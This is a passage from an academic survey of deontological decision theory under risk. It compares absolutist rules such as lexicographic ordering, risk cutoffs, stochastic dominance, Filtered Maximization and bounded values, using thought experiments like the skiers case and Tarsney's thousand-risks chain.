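This example also shows that the rule violates independence. Destroying any particular city is forbidden, so it ranks below doing nothing. Choosing a city at random is a mixture of ten such acts. Independence requires a mixture of options that are all worse than doing nothing to be worse than doing nothing, but the rule ranks this mixture above doing nothing. The rule also violates continuity, because its ranking jumps at the limit.

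The rule could also limit the expected number of innocent victims. That would save the cities, but it would bring back Huemer's objection about the courts, which are bound to have many innocent victims over the years.

### Ignoring improbable events

Lee-Stronach's solution to the Low Risk Problem keeps the lexicographic rule but ignores some improbable states of the world. A person drops any state much less probable than the most probable one, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and applies the rule. Suppose the official ignores states at odds below 1:99. She then ignores the 0.001 chance that pedestrians will be careless if she raises the speed limit. The lists become (0, 1) for raising the limit and (-0.9, -1) for keeping it, so she raises it.

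The cutoff can vary between situations. Lee-Stronach proposes the one that would maximise expected lexicographic value if followed as a general policy. An official who investigated every far-fetched danger would have less time for likely ones, so ignoring some dangers may make the public safer. This argument justifies ignoring possibilities that would take time to assess, but it gives a weaker reason to ignore the risk in the example, where the official already knows that raising the limit has the lower expected safety. Lee-Stronach concedes that agents who could handle very small probabilities would face the Low Risk Problem again.

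He argues that the Agglomeration Problem comes from describing the possibilities carelessly. We can test this on the skiers by assuming that the woman ignores states with a probability below 0.05.

| State | Probability | Odds against the most probable state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skier is innocent | 0.9409 | |
| Only the first is innocent | 0.0291 | about 1:32 |
| Only the second is innocent | 0.0291 | about 1:32 |
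| Both are innocent | 0.0009 | about 1:1,045 |

She ignores every state in which a skier is innocent, so she may shoot both. But if she uses only two states, "neither is innocent" and "at least one is innocent", the second has a probability of 0.0591 and odds of about 1:16. She then has to count it, and the lexicographic rule forbids her to shoot even one skier. Her verdicts are consistent under each description, but the two descriptions give opposite verdicts. Lee-Stronach says that the right description has to come from the moral theory, which must specify whether the relevant risks are risks to identified people or the risk that someone or other will be a victim.

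Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that how states are described can depend on details with no moral importance. Two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and both ignore states with a probability below 0.003. If it goes astray, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians, so he cannot ignore the risk. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.002, so she ignores both and fires. An odds cutoff of 1:300 gives the same result.

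A person who ignores a state also ignores how bad its outcomes would be. The official would raise the speed limit even if the level 1 loss when pedestrians are careless were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

Lee-Stronach's rule violates independence as well as continuity. As with a chance constraint, mixing a too-risky option with enough of a safe one can bring the risk below the cutoff, and the mixture may then rank above the safe option.

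Martin Smith follows Lee-Stronach in using several levels of utility and ignoring some risks, but he selects those risks differently. On what he calls the normic account, the risk of an outcome depends on how abnormal it would be, not on how probable it is. For example, if three reliable witnesses identify a defendant, his innocence would be abnormal, because something must have gone wrong for all three to be mistaken. If the only evidence against him is that he was one of 100 people in a building, 97 of whom took part in a robbery, his innocence would be unlikely but not abnormal.

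Abnormality need not add up as probability does. If "one event or the other" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, then risks that are negligible individually remain negligible together, and the Agglomeration Problem does not arise. Whether the woman may shoot the skiers depends on the kind of evidence behind the figure of 0.03. If the same events count as abnormal whatever she does, ignoring them also preserves independence, because mixing options makes no event more or less abnormal. But she may then ignore something almost certain to happen. If every wrongful conviction would be very abnormal, so would the event that at least one occurs in a million cases, although its probability is close to one.

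### Tarsney's argument from stochastic dominance

In 2016, Jackson and Smith extended their objection from absolutism to deontology in general. They also objected that any particular risk limit is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a principle that almost everyone accepts.

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands on tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands on heads. The first ticket does worse if the coin lands on heads, but it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. Tarsney argues that nobody should choose a dominated option, because any reason for choosing it is at least as good a reason for choosing the option that dominates it.

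He applies the principle to a man who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. In this example, keeping a promise has infinite value and breaking one has infinite disvalue.

| Option | If he promised | If he did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help to paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | -∞ | 20 |

If the probability that he promised is 0.5, both options have a 0.5 chance of being worth at least 20. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 0.5 chance of that, so painting dominates and he ought to help. At a probability of 0.49, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold of 0.5 therefore follows from the argument. It falls to 0.4 if his team has a one in three chance of losing and a loss would make the game worth -10.

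The argument depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good. If keeping it were worth 5, painting would dominate only if it were certain that he had promised. Tarsney reports that the argument does not need this assumption when a person is also uncertain about other things that affect every option's value equally. The limit can then fall close to zero.

Even so, 0.5 is a lenient limit for grave wrongs. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not feel free to sentence someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. He answers that avoiding dominated options is only a minimum requirement, and that a deontologist may add stricter ones.

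Stochastic dominance satisfies independence, because mixing two options with a third in the same proportion shrinks by the same factor all the differences between their probabilities of doing at least as well as a given outcome. It violates both continuity and completeness, because a gamble with a positive chance of a good outcome and a positive chance of disaster neither dominates a certain modest outcome nor is dominated by it.

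Tarsney handles the skiers with a separate principle, Minimalism, which says that a moral theory evaluates each simple choice on its own and that a combination of choices inherits its status from them. If the woman may shoot each skier, she may shoot both. This holds even if she shoots both with one bullet, because she still makes two choices, just as a person who presses one button to tell a lie and steal money has chosen to do both.

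But suppose she can only shoot both skiers or neither. She then faces one choice, with a risk of 0.0591, and under a limit of 0.05 she must let all twenty people die. So whether she may fire one bullet at both skiers depends on whether she could have fired two separately. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive" but thinks every absolutist has to accept something at least as awkward.

### Filters and bounded values

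Barrington sets out five conditions for an absolutist rule and illustrates four of them with an example in which Gary, who must not kill anyone, is late for work.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable Risk: no benefit justifies a large risk of violating a duty | Gary may not drive a dangerous car |
| Acceptable Risk: benefits can justify a small enough risk | He may drive a well-maintained car |
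| Violation Variance: worse violations count for more | He should avoid a car that is no more likely to crash but would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it did |
| Risk Variance: more probable violations count for more | He should prefer a self-driving car that is safer and otherwise the same |
| Precedence: some duties outrank others | A person may not kill to save lives, but must put saving lives before lesser goods |

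Assigning infinite disvalue fails the second condition, because it rules out even the well-maintained car if Gary can stay at home without risk. Ignoring small probabilities solves this problem, but then the nuclear car is no worse than the others. The lexicographic rule with a cutoff can represent the greater disaster, but it makes Gary indifferent between two cars whose risks he ignores.

Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, has two steps. A person first gives each outcome a duty value, which measures how well she upholds her duties in it, and discards every act whose expected duty value is too low. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Because she never treats a small probability as zero, she can still distinguish between two safe cars. But since both pass the filter, she has to count possible deaths again at the second step to do so.

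Suppose that killing an innocent skier has a duty value of -1 and that the filter discards any option with an expected duty value below -0.05. Shooting one skier has an expected duty value of -0.03, so the filter allows it, but shooting both has -0.06, so the filter discards it. The Agglomeration Problem therefore remains unless the woman evaluates the two shots together, in which case she faces the juror's difficulty with a budget. When there is only one kind of violation, the filter is a chance constraint, so it violates independence by the same dilution and also violates continuity.

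A proposal that Barrington attributes to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) changes the values instead. Each additional benefit counts for less than the one before, and the total stays within a bound. In Barrington's example, a violation has a value of -10,000,000 and all other goods together are worth less than 1,000. No benefit can justify a risk of violation above 1 in 10,000, but a large enough benefit can justify a smaller risk. This is an ordinary expected utility function, so it satisfies all four axioms. It keeps the strict priority among sure outcomes but gives it up under risk. Barrington accepts that the proposal meets the first four conditions but argues that it has trouble with several ranks of duty.

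Bounded values raise a question about which benefits to count together. Suppose two acts each bring a benefit worth 900 and carry a risk of 0.00008, which reduces the act's value by 800. Each act alone then has a net value of 100. Together, the benefits are worth at most 1,000 and the risks reduce the value by about 1,600, so a person should not do both. This does not violate Huemer's principle, because the second act is no longer worthwhile once she has done the first.

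But she then has to know how much good she has already done. Lee-Stronach considers a donor who cured many headaches last year. If those cures still count, further cures are almost worthless. If the count restarts with each donation instead, she can do more good just by paying in instalments.

| Rule | Continuity | Independence | Strict priority under risk | Shooting both skiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
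| Infinite disvalue | No | No | Only between safe and risky acts | Forbidden |
| Lexicographic rule | No | Yes | Always | Forbidden |
| Limit on total risk | No | No | Above the limit | Forbidden |
| Limit for each person | No | No | Above the limit | Allowed |
| Ignoring improbable states | No | No | For the states that count | Depends on how one describes the states |
| Ignoring abnormal events | No | Yes, if the same events are always abnormal | For normal events | Depends on the evidence |
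| Stochastic dominance | No | Yes, but not completeness | Only at high probabilities | Allowed |
| Filtered Maximization | No | No | Below the cutoff in duty value | Forbidden if judged together |
| Bounded values | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the values |

### A thousand small risks

Tarsney ends with a chain of cases that tests any rule tolerating some risk. A woman can save ten people for certain by taking a 0.01 risk of killing another, innocent person. If she may do so, it seems that a thousand people may each do the same, independently and with different victims, although the probability that at least one innocent person dies is about 0.99996. If they may, one woman may do it a thousand times in her life. If so, she may also do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button with the same effect.

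Next, suppose the master button is the only one. Then suppose the targets are linked so that exactly ten of the thousand are innocent. Finally, suppose she learns the names of the ten. If she presses the button, she will certainly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must forbid.

Each rule stops the agent at a different point. The lexicographic rule forbids even the first act if doing nothing carries no risk. A limit of 0.05 on the total risk from one agent's acts stops her at the sixth. Minimalism stops her when the master button is the only one, which Tarsney considers the least implausible place to stop. A limit on the risk to each target lets her continue until she learns the names, because until then each target has only a 0.01 chance of being an innocent victim.

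Huemer recommends accepting the conclusion and giving up absolutism. He thinks moderate deontology, on which large enough benefits can justify violating a duty, escapes the problem. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with finite weight W, a probability p of violation counts against it with weight pW. Suppose W is measured in lives saved and the weights of several killings add up. The woman may then run the first risk if 0.01W is less than 10, and she may kill the ten people she can name if 10W is less than 10,000. Each condition holds exactly when W is below 1,000, so anyone who uses this rule and accepts the first case must also accept the last.
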